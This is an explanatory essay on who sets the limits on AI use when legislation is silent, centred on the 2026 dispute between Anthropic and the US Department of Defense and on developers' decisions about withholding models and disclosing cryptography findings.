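# Who Decides the Limits on AI Use When the Law Is Silent, and Whether Legislatures Can Keep Pace

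## What it means for the law to be silent on a use of AI

The law is silent on a use of artificial intelligence (AI) when no statute, meaning a law passed by a legislature, addresses that use. Other kinds of law may still apply. Constitutions limit what governments may do with any tool, treaties govern the conduct of war, and general rules on fraud, negligence or property cover people who use AI as they cover everyone else. But elected lawmakers have not made a rule about the use itself, such as one on whether an army may let a model choose targets.

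Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build the most capable models and sell access to businesses, private users and governments under terms of use. These terms matter most when no statute forbids a use, because they may then be the only specific limit on it. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a public dispute over such terms after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

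The law's silence matters most for AGI-relevant decisions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. A decision is AGI-relevant if it concerns building, releasing or using AGI, or AI on the way to it, and its consequences are hard to reverse. One example is a defense ministry considering a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human decision on each attack, since nobody can undo a mistaken strike. Another is a company deciding whether to release a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can never recall the copies. A third is a company using its current model to design a stronger one. This is less obviously irreversible, but each new model may arrive before anyone has properly tested the last, and rivals who see the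 gain will feel pressure to do the same.

### The pacing problem

Legislatures often have no rule ready because technology tends to change faster than the laws that govern it. Scholars call this the pacing problem, a name that owes much to the Pacing Project at Arizona State University. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), which collects the project's work, describes a widening gap in which computing power and biological knowledge grow exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react.

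One of the book's own examples suggests that slowness is only part of the problem. The US Congress acted in good time when it tied certain clean-air requirements to the ozone standard of the day, but the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the standard changed, it would have been absurd to enforce the old requirements unaltered.

Margan points out in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that regulators sometimes wait on purpose to see what a technology does and whether it survives. He reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is inordinate and unreasonable. People disagree about when a lag reaches that point. Adam Thierer, writing in 2018 for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose writers want politicians to leave technology alone, thinks innovation advocates are broadly right to see a "pacing benefit" in the lag,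 though he accepts that some harms are large enough to need oversight.

Military AI is a documented case of legislation moving more slowly than the technology. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets US defense policy, is one of the few large bills that Congress passes every year. The act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Department of Defense until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast those dates with the pace of the industry, where developers release new frontier models many times a year. Three weeks after the act became law, the Department of War (2026), as the current administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a schedule for deploying the latest models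 within 30 days of their public release. On that schedule, the military will have deployed several generations of models before the assessment framework exists.

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) objects to the picture of a race between law and technology because it treats each as if it were at some measurable stage of progress. Most new devices need no legal response (her example is the electric can opener). Problems arise when a technology lets people do something that the writers of existing rules did not anticipate. The useful question about a given use of AI is therefore how well the existing rules fit it, and a rule can fit badly in more than one way.

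### Three kinds of silence

The law is most plainly silent when no statute addresses the conduct. Bennett Moses observes that nobody thought a law for vehicles on fixed track was necessary until railways became technically possible. Fully autonomous weapons come close to this case in the United States. According to *Who sets the limits of artificial intelligence in the military sphere* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ECIJA, Congress has not prohibited them, and the main text is Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense policy. The directive requires testing, review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban the weapons. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

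Sometimes an old law does apply, but its drafters had other conditions in mind. When businesses moved their records onto computers, lawyers had to ask whether stored data counted as "writing" under statutes that require certain contracts to be in writing. A court can settle that question by interpreting the statute. The problem is harder when the words still clearly apply but the facts have changed. The think tank CEPA gives an example from intelligence work, in which linguists and analysts are scarce, so agencies have had to choose whom to watch. A legislature writing surveillance rules then could count on the staff shortage to limit surveillance. If a model can read everything an agency collects, the same rules allow far more surveillance than before, even though nobody has voted for the increase.

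The remaining kind of silence is easy to miss because a statute does mention the subject. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and told it to form a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not artificial general intelligence. Congress also asked for guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". The committee's members, all senior defense officials, decide what both phrases mean. Waivers of Directive 3000.09 also leave the decision to an official. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review of an autonomous weapon for urgent military need, and since the 2026 act the department must send Congress written reasons within 30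 days.

Basumallik and colleagues call it understandable that Congress set no performance thresholds for military models, since a threshold in a statute may soon be outdated and then be hard to change. Lawyers use the term delegation when the legislature instead gives an agency the power to write or update the detailed rules. Delegation eases the pacing problem by moving the choice to a body that can act faster.

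The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Conduct that no statute addresses may call for a new one, while an outdated statute needs amendment or a court willing to reinterpret it. Where the law leaves the choice to an official, lawmakers can narrow that discretion or monitor its use. Bennett Moses's list of legal problems (a need for special laws, uncertainty, rules that cover too much or too little, and obsolescence) fits the first two situations well but delegation less well. *Structuring Techlaw*, by Crootof and Ard, adds the missing category of "institutional uncertainties", meaning doubts about which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to apply the law and update it.

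### What can fill the gap

Three instruments can set a limit on a use of AI. Two of them need no legislature.

| | Who writes it | Whom it binds | How fast it can change | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage policy** | The developer | Customers who accept it by contract | As fast as the developer likes, subject to contracts already signed | The developer, by suing, blocking requests or withdrawing access |
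| **Procurement terms** | The government as buyer, with whatever changes the seller can win | The parties to the contract | Days to months | Mostly the government while the work goes on; the seller afterwards, through a dispute process |
| **Statute** | The legislature | Everyone within its scope, officials included | Usually months to years | Courts, regulators and prosecutors |

A usage policy is a developer's set of rules on what customers may do with its model. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) describes such policies as an attempt by private companies to impose limits where clear institutional frameworks are absent. One company's policy does not bind a rival's customers, and it may have little effect even on the company's own customers if the model runs where the company cannot monitor it. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy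 by Contract* that enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls a developer can keep once its model is part of a government system or another firm's product. Anthropic's model Claude, for instance, reached classified military networks through software from the contractor Palantir, so more than one contract could apply to its use.

A government can quickly change its procurement terms, the conditions it writes into its contracts when it buys. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law does not forbid, even if the developer's own policy prohibits it. OpenAI negotiated its agreement with the department in a few days and announced amendments within days of signing.

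An agency can quickly reverse the contract terms it proposes for AI, as the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, did in 2026 without a vote in any legislature. Early that year GSA drafted its own clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which contracting officers would have had to insert in every contract for AI capabilities. The draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". Industry objected, and by June GSA had published a revised draft that confines the licence to the purposes in each contract, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

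Such terms formally bind only the parties that sign, but their practical reach is wider. The Department of Defense is the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that its conditions can become de facto rules beyond military systems. Enforcement favors the government, which can usually end a contract at its convenience or direct changes to the work. Under ordinary federal contracts, a contractor who thinks the government has broken the terms must typically keep working and seek money later. Tillipman adds that much of the reporting points to a looser type of deal, the "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the usual disputes statute. Under such an agreement, the seller has only the remedies it negotiated.

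A statute binds people who never agreed to it, and someone other than the buyer and seller enforces it. Crowell & Moring report that New York Attorney General Letitia James created a unit in November 2026 to lead enforcement of the state's RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Passing a statute takes time, though legislatures are not always as slow as their reputation suggests. Section 1535 was proposed in March 2025 and enacted that December, but it only created a committee, and it had the advantage of being part of a bill that Congress passes every year.

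### The argument that someone decides by default

If two of these instruments need no legislature, decisions can still be made when a legislature does nothing. Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, made this point about the internet in January 2000. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he argued that software regulates what people can do online, that programmers choose how it does so, and that "when government steps aside, it's not as if nothing takes its place". A similar argument can be made about AI.

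1. The use is possible now.
2. Someone must permit or refuse it.
3. No statute settles the matter.
4. So whoever controls access to the model, or the money that pays for it, settles the matter.

The default decision-maker is the person or body that in practice sets the limit when no statute does. The argument is plausible, but each step needs some correction.

Premise 1 is stronger than the argument requires. A use only has to look near enough to be worth bargaining over. Anthropic says that its contracts with the Department of Defense never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as uses. The two sides still fought over them, because a contract allocates the right to future uses as well as present ones. While a use is still remote, a legislature can wait without handing the choice to anybody.

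A private person may generally do what no rule forbids without asking anyone's permission, so the second premise is wrong as it stands. Governments, too, can often treat the law's silence as permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the two uses his company refused are both technically "legal" under US law, according to Deseret News (2026). A better version of the premise would be that a possible use goes ahead unless someone able to stop it does so. Permission may therefore require no act from anyone, while refusal requires a party with both the will and the means to withhold something.

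Governments are a more complicated case, because officials need a source of authority for what they do. The classic American discussion is Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Later courts have relied heavily on his opinion. Jackson described a "zone of twilight" in which Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, and conceded that its inertia may "enable, if not invite" the President to act alone. That supports the default argument. But he also held that the executive has only delegated powers, and he found that Congress had not been silent on seizing private property, since three statutory policies were inconsistent with what Truman had done.

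That result also bears on premise 3. People who say that no statute settles a question have sometimes not looked hard enough, and statutes are not the only law. Dickinson (2026) goes further and argues that the most powerful tools for governing new technology are the general-purpose ones of the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, and that special AI statutes tend to be brittle and to protect established firms. I think this is a good reply to anyone who infers that any use is allowed because no AI statute forbids it. It is a weaker reply to the default argument, because a court rules when somebody brings a case, usually after the event. Tillipman expects disputes over military AI contracts to end months or years after the contested use. If the consequences are hard to reverse, someone has in effect decided by then. The premise survives in a narrower form: often no statute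 or court settles the matter before the use begins.

The conclusion's "whoever controls access or money" is usually at least two parties. Daniel Castro, in Tech Policy Press, treats the Anthropic dispute as a fairly ordinary procurement disagreement, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. Each side can then veto the deal, but a veto gives it little leverage if the other side has good alternatives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he expected at least one competitor to tell the government, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want". If a competitor is willing to do that, a developer's refusal may change who supplies the model without preventing the use.

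The seller's position can also weaken after the sale. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Outsiders sometimes influence the terms too. OpenAI's amendments followed an open letter from hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google and a boycott by users. The default can therefore be shared or contested, and it can change during the contract.

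With these repairs, the argument supports a modest factual claim. When a use of AI is feasible and no law settles it in time, some party's action or inaction will set the limit, and control over the model and the budget largely explains which party. This does not establish who ought to have that power. A developer may be able to block a use without any right to make policy for a country, and a department may be able to pay for one without having asked the country's voters. Deciding who ought to have the power requires a further premise about authority, competence or legitimacy. Hegseth and Alan Rozenshtein could both accept every step of the default argument and still disagree about that premise. Hegseth holds that the government, not vendors, should determine lawful military use. Rozenshtein, in Lawfare, objects to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO" and wants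 Congress to set the terms.

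## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned limits on the use of Claude that the department had worked under for more than a year. Most of the public evidence comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic filed in March 2026, which made private emails and internal memos public. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts and noted where the parties disagreed. Lin decided most of the claims in Anthropic's favor. Neither side disputes most of the events she describes, but the government contests her reading of its motives.

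### Claude in government before the dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, models that Anthropic made for national security customers and offered on looser terms than its commercial ones. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It never permitted mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems.

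The department kept expanding its use of Claude on these terms. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work. A month later Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. To Anthropic's knowledge, nobody at the department objected to the two limits when it began using these models.

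That is weaker evidence of consent than it looks, because officials who clear a supplier for secret work are checking its security and may pay little attention to its terms of use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the later negotiations. According to Fortune (2026), he said on a podcast that the department's reliance on Anthropic had shocked him.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

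The two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department of Defense AI platform, in September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which the company filed in its second lawsuit. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the department was pressing four leading developers to accept this standard, even for weapons development and intelligence collection.

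Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions and kept two.

The first was on mass surveillance of Americans, which means collecting or analysing data on large numbers of the country's residents without suspecting any of them individually. Amodei argued that a powerful model can assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from public data that reveal little separately, such as the person's movements, browsing and acquaintances. He thought existing law "was not written to address" this. Anthropic also worried that Claude might mistakenly gather more information about Americans than its user had asked for, and so break privacy law.

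The second was on the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. Amodei wrote in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that frontier models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

If models become reliable enough, the objection to autonomous weapons loses most of its force, and Anthropic could lift that restriction without changing its views. The main objection to surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because better models can piece together more information about people. Only a change in the law, or in Anthropic's opinion of the law, would remove that objection. The weapons restriction was therefore a judgment about Anthropic's product, while the surveillance restriction was largely a judgment about public policy.

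### The emails between Amodei and Michael

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. The correspondence stayed polite, but an early conversation did lasting damage. Michael later stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an exchange from the same period, perhaps the same meeting. Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States and an Anthropic model that could help stop them, and Amodei's answer outraged him.

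Michael took all this to mean that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. Anthropic denies ever asking for one and says it offered contract language disclaiming any such authority. Both accounts can be largely true. A limit with no exceptions keeps the supplier out of operations entirely, but in an emergency it might block something that nobody wanted to block. If the supplier offers to grant exceptions, someone at the company has to be available to decide on them during an attack. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, but it could easily sound worse to a military planner than the original restriction.

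From January 9, 2026, Michael could also rely on the "any lawful use" order in Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum. After some weeks without an answer, he wrote to Amodei that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a revised view, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei restated the two limits. In an email of January 15, he explained the proposed guardrails in detail. He said that they came from the company's knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

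Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected sorting weapons by purpose, writing that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". Amodei mainly replied that US law allows some domestic surveillance, so a promise to keep to "lawful" uses would not rule out what worried him. On February 15 he was still trying to clear up misunderstandings, and wrote in an email that some of Anthropic's intent may have been lost in the exchange of legal drafts. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) later published the email. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

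Both sides also argued their case in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. Michael complained to reporters about companies that sell AI to the department and then "don't let it do Department of War things".

The dispute worsened after US forces raided Venezuela in early January and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said in the podcast interview that Anthropic later asked Palantir about the use of its AI in the raid. He took the question as a warning that Anthropic might withdraw its software during a future operation. Lin's August order probably describes the same incident, without naming the operation, when it says that an Anthropic executive "questioned" a use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor. The evidence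 before the court does not establish whether the executive doubted the model's competence, the legality of the mission or something else. Before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

### The two threats

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act.

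A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it allows the department to exclude the supplier from sensitive systems and contracts. One of the statutes that Hegseth later used defines the risk as the chance that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The department had never applied the designation to an American company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry to meet national defense needs. Hegseth proposed using it to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

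The district court found these threats contradictory, because the first implies that the company is a grave danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable. In March, Lin cited the contradiction to show how little notice Anthropic had of the case against it. In her August order, she went further and treated it as evidence that officials did not sincerely fear sabotage.

The department has a partial answer in that a buyer can depend heavily on a supplier and distrust it for that very reason. Michael described the situation in similar terms. Such dependence is a reason to find a replacement or to secure the supply by force of law, but it does not support a finding that the supplier may be a saboteur. If officials had believed that Anthropic might sabotage its software, compelling it to deliver more would have increased the danger. The two threats are easier to understand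 as bargaining, because under either one Anthropic could no longer keep both its restrictions and its military business.

Anthropic responded publicly on February 26 with a statement by Amodei. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeated his reasons for excluding the two uses and said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the department's request. The company also rejected a last draft from the department. According to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said that the draft was framed as a compromise but contained "legalese" that would let the military set the safeguards aside whenever it liked. Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, had already posted that the department would not "let ANY company dictate the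 terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Michael accused Amodei of having a "God-complex" and of wanting to control the US military personally.

### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Department of Defense would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition, and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints.

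A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the future of the armed forces. He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred any business that works with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that this order had no statutory basis. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months.

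Civilian agencies complied quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform that day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use the model on Saturday, February 28, and the Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending all use. None of these agencies had been negotiating with Anthropic about weapons or surveillance.

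Michael, still the department's negotiator, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Anthropic received two letters about it, each based on a different statute. In a March 5 memo, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. According to Anthropic, Hegseth also cancelled the $200 million agreement. Lin found the designation unlawful under one statute in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

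Talks continued anyway. On the morning of March 4, after Hegseth had signed but before the letters arrived, Michael sent Amodei new contract language. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Two days earlier, his memo had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with the memo. Michael may have hoped that a late agreement would make the designation unnecessary, but in that case the designation was serving as leverage in a negotiation, a purpose not mentioned in the statute. Soon afterwards, Amodei spoke of "productive conversations" over the previous several days, and Michael replied on X that there was no active negotiation, as Fortune (2026) reported.

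### What each side was defending

Michael's memo is the department's most considered statement of its reasons from the time. He wrote that the risk had grown in stages, from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to a threat. It rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the department more than the law did, and again when the company, as he saw it, claimed a role in approving operations. It grew further, he said, when Anthropic used the negotiations for publicity and became hostile in the press. Finally, the company had questioned a use of its technology during active operations. These concerns all reflected a fear that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat.

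The technical part of this argument did not hold up well. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. By summer, the government's lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

The complaint about publicity suggests that the department was punishing Anthropic for what it said, and Lin read the events this way. In an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court instead called Anthropic's refusal the impetus for the designation.

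The department's central argument does not depend on either point. Soldiers cannot foresee every situation in which they will need a tool, and a private company's terms may bind them in a case that nobody imagined. On this view, elected leaders and the law should limit the military, and a supplier should not add limits of its own.

Anthropic argued that it was describing what its product could safely do. A manufacturer that refuses to certify a part for some purpose is not commanding the military, and the department could still buy from other companies. Anthropic also said giving up these two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

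The two sides were closer than their public statements suggest. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and the department asked only for uses that the law allows. They disagreed about whether a contract term that rules out a use in advance is itself a military decision. Anthropic's position, that it is not, is more persuasive for autonomous weapons, where the company objected that Claude might fail, than for surveillance, where it mainly objected that the law permits too much. A department official could fairly reply that deciding what the law should permit is not a supplier's job. Anthropic could answer that it was not deciding this for the country, only declining to take part.

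### Forty-nine days

Trump's ban came 49 days after Hegseth's memorandum, and Anthropic had three days to answer the final demand. No legislature voted on either of the contested uses during those 49 days, and Congress took no part in the decision. Hegseth notified several congressional committees by letter when he made the designation, but he did not explain in the letters which less intrusive measures he had considered, although the statute required it.

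Congress had supplied most of the legal tools used in the dispute, some of them long before. Hegseth drew on the Defense Production Act and two supply chain provisions, one from the defense authorization act for 2011 and one from 2018. Congress wrote both provisions with hostile outsiders in mind. The government could use these laws to penalize a refusal, but none of them addresses whether the military may use a model for mass surveillance of Americans or for attacks on people without a human decision, and no other statute settled whether the refusal was right.

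Seven weeks is very little time for a legislature to act, though the count could reasonably start earlier. When Trump banned Claude, federal agencies had been using it for about 15 months, and the demand for all lawful uses was about five months old. Congress passed a defense authorization act in December 2025, during the negotiations, that prohibited neither use. But the negotiations were still private then. News coverage of the disagreement appeared in January and February, so lawmakers had only weeks in which they could have known there was anything to vote on.

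## Decisions on release, research and pace taken without a statute

Developers also decide which models to release, what research to do with them and how fast to build the next ones. In 2026 these decisions affected the security of web browsers, banking systems and private messages, and therefore people with no connection to any military contract. No federal statute specified what the companies had to do. Officials took part in some of the decisions, mostly through private conversations and once through an old law that nobody had previously applied to the use of an AI model.

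### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was too good at breaking into software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's own account of the decision, reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

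Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It planned to let defenders repair their systems before other developers had equally capable models, and to delay the general release of such models until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

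Anthropic's only authority for these decisions was its ownership of the model. No federal law required it to release Mythos Preview or to ask permission first. The company said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do, but it did not present the decision as one they had approved. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, and Anthropic announced no procedure for contesting a refusal. Access mattered because a software maker could use the model to look for flaws in its own products before attackers did. Without it, the maker had to rely on somebody else to look. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be better placed to oversee such work in the medium term. In October it widened access through three tiers for security professionals, and it continued to set the terms itself.

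Withholding a model is easier to defend than releasing one, because the company can change its mind later. If Anthropic was too cautious, some people went without a useful product for a few months, but nobody could have undone the damage if it had released the model and attackers had used it against hospitals. It is harder to decide who should choose the organizations that get access in the meantime. Anthropic's only special claim to make that choice was that it knew the model best.

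On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models. The government had not disclosed the text of the order when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so outsiders had to rely on the company's description. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

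A statute did exist here, but it was an export control law that Congress had written for transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of that law that left doubt about whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system. Anthropic would have had trouble getting a court to settle the question, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agency action. A company can argue only that the department violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers.

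Officials then applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials concluded GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those of the restricted Anthropic models, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split it into restricted tiers. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power that Lutnick had just used, but it wanted Congress to write that power into law. Its statement, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

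### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Customers notice when a company withdraws a model, but a company's internal research can stay secret for months, as can an official's request to stop that research.

Anthropic was at first quite open about using its models to attack cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July 2026 it published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both at little risk.

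Findings about cryptography in current use alarmed officials later in the year. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency responsible for breaking and protecting codes, urged an immediate move to newer encryption. It said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some current systems, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

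The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request at that point. VandeHei (2026) gave a similar account in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. He could not establish whether every company had paused.

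On December 8, the NSA disputed the earlier reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Two news organizations have reported the request, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed people.

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had been in "close consultation" with the government "on what to disclose and when". They announced no pause and did not mention the reported request. They defended such testing and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they said they had restricted access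 to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks.

The decision was therefore partly shared. The companies kept control of the research, at least in public, and agreed with officials on what to disclose and when. This required no statute, because an agency can ask for anything that a company is free to refuse, and a company is generally free to keep its own findings secret. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, appealed instead to a promise. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes his statement that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President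 Trump and six AI companies signed in September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

There is a good argument for secrecy in this case. Nobody can take back a published attack, and a bank can follow the advice to switch to the newer standards without knowing the details of the weakness, because those standards rely on different mathematics. The drawback is that outsiders cannot judge how urgent the switch is. In the days around the warnings, cryptocurrencies plunged, cybersecurity stocks soared, and one US official told people they did not have to hoard food. The best public evidence of how seriously Anthropic and OpenAI took their findings may be that they moved the migration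 of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but still thinks the handling of the cryptography findings was smart. Both judgments could be correct. An official with secret evidence may well decide wisely, but a company that disagrees cannot easily complain in public without exposing what the secrecy is meant to protect, and the people whose data are at stake do not learn that a decision was made.

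### Companies judging their own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety policy that requires extra precautions when a model reaches specified levels of capability. Each company sets those levels and judges whether its own models have reached them.

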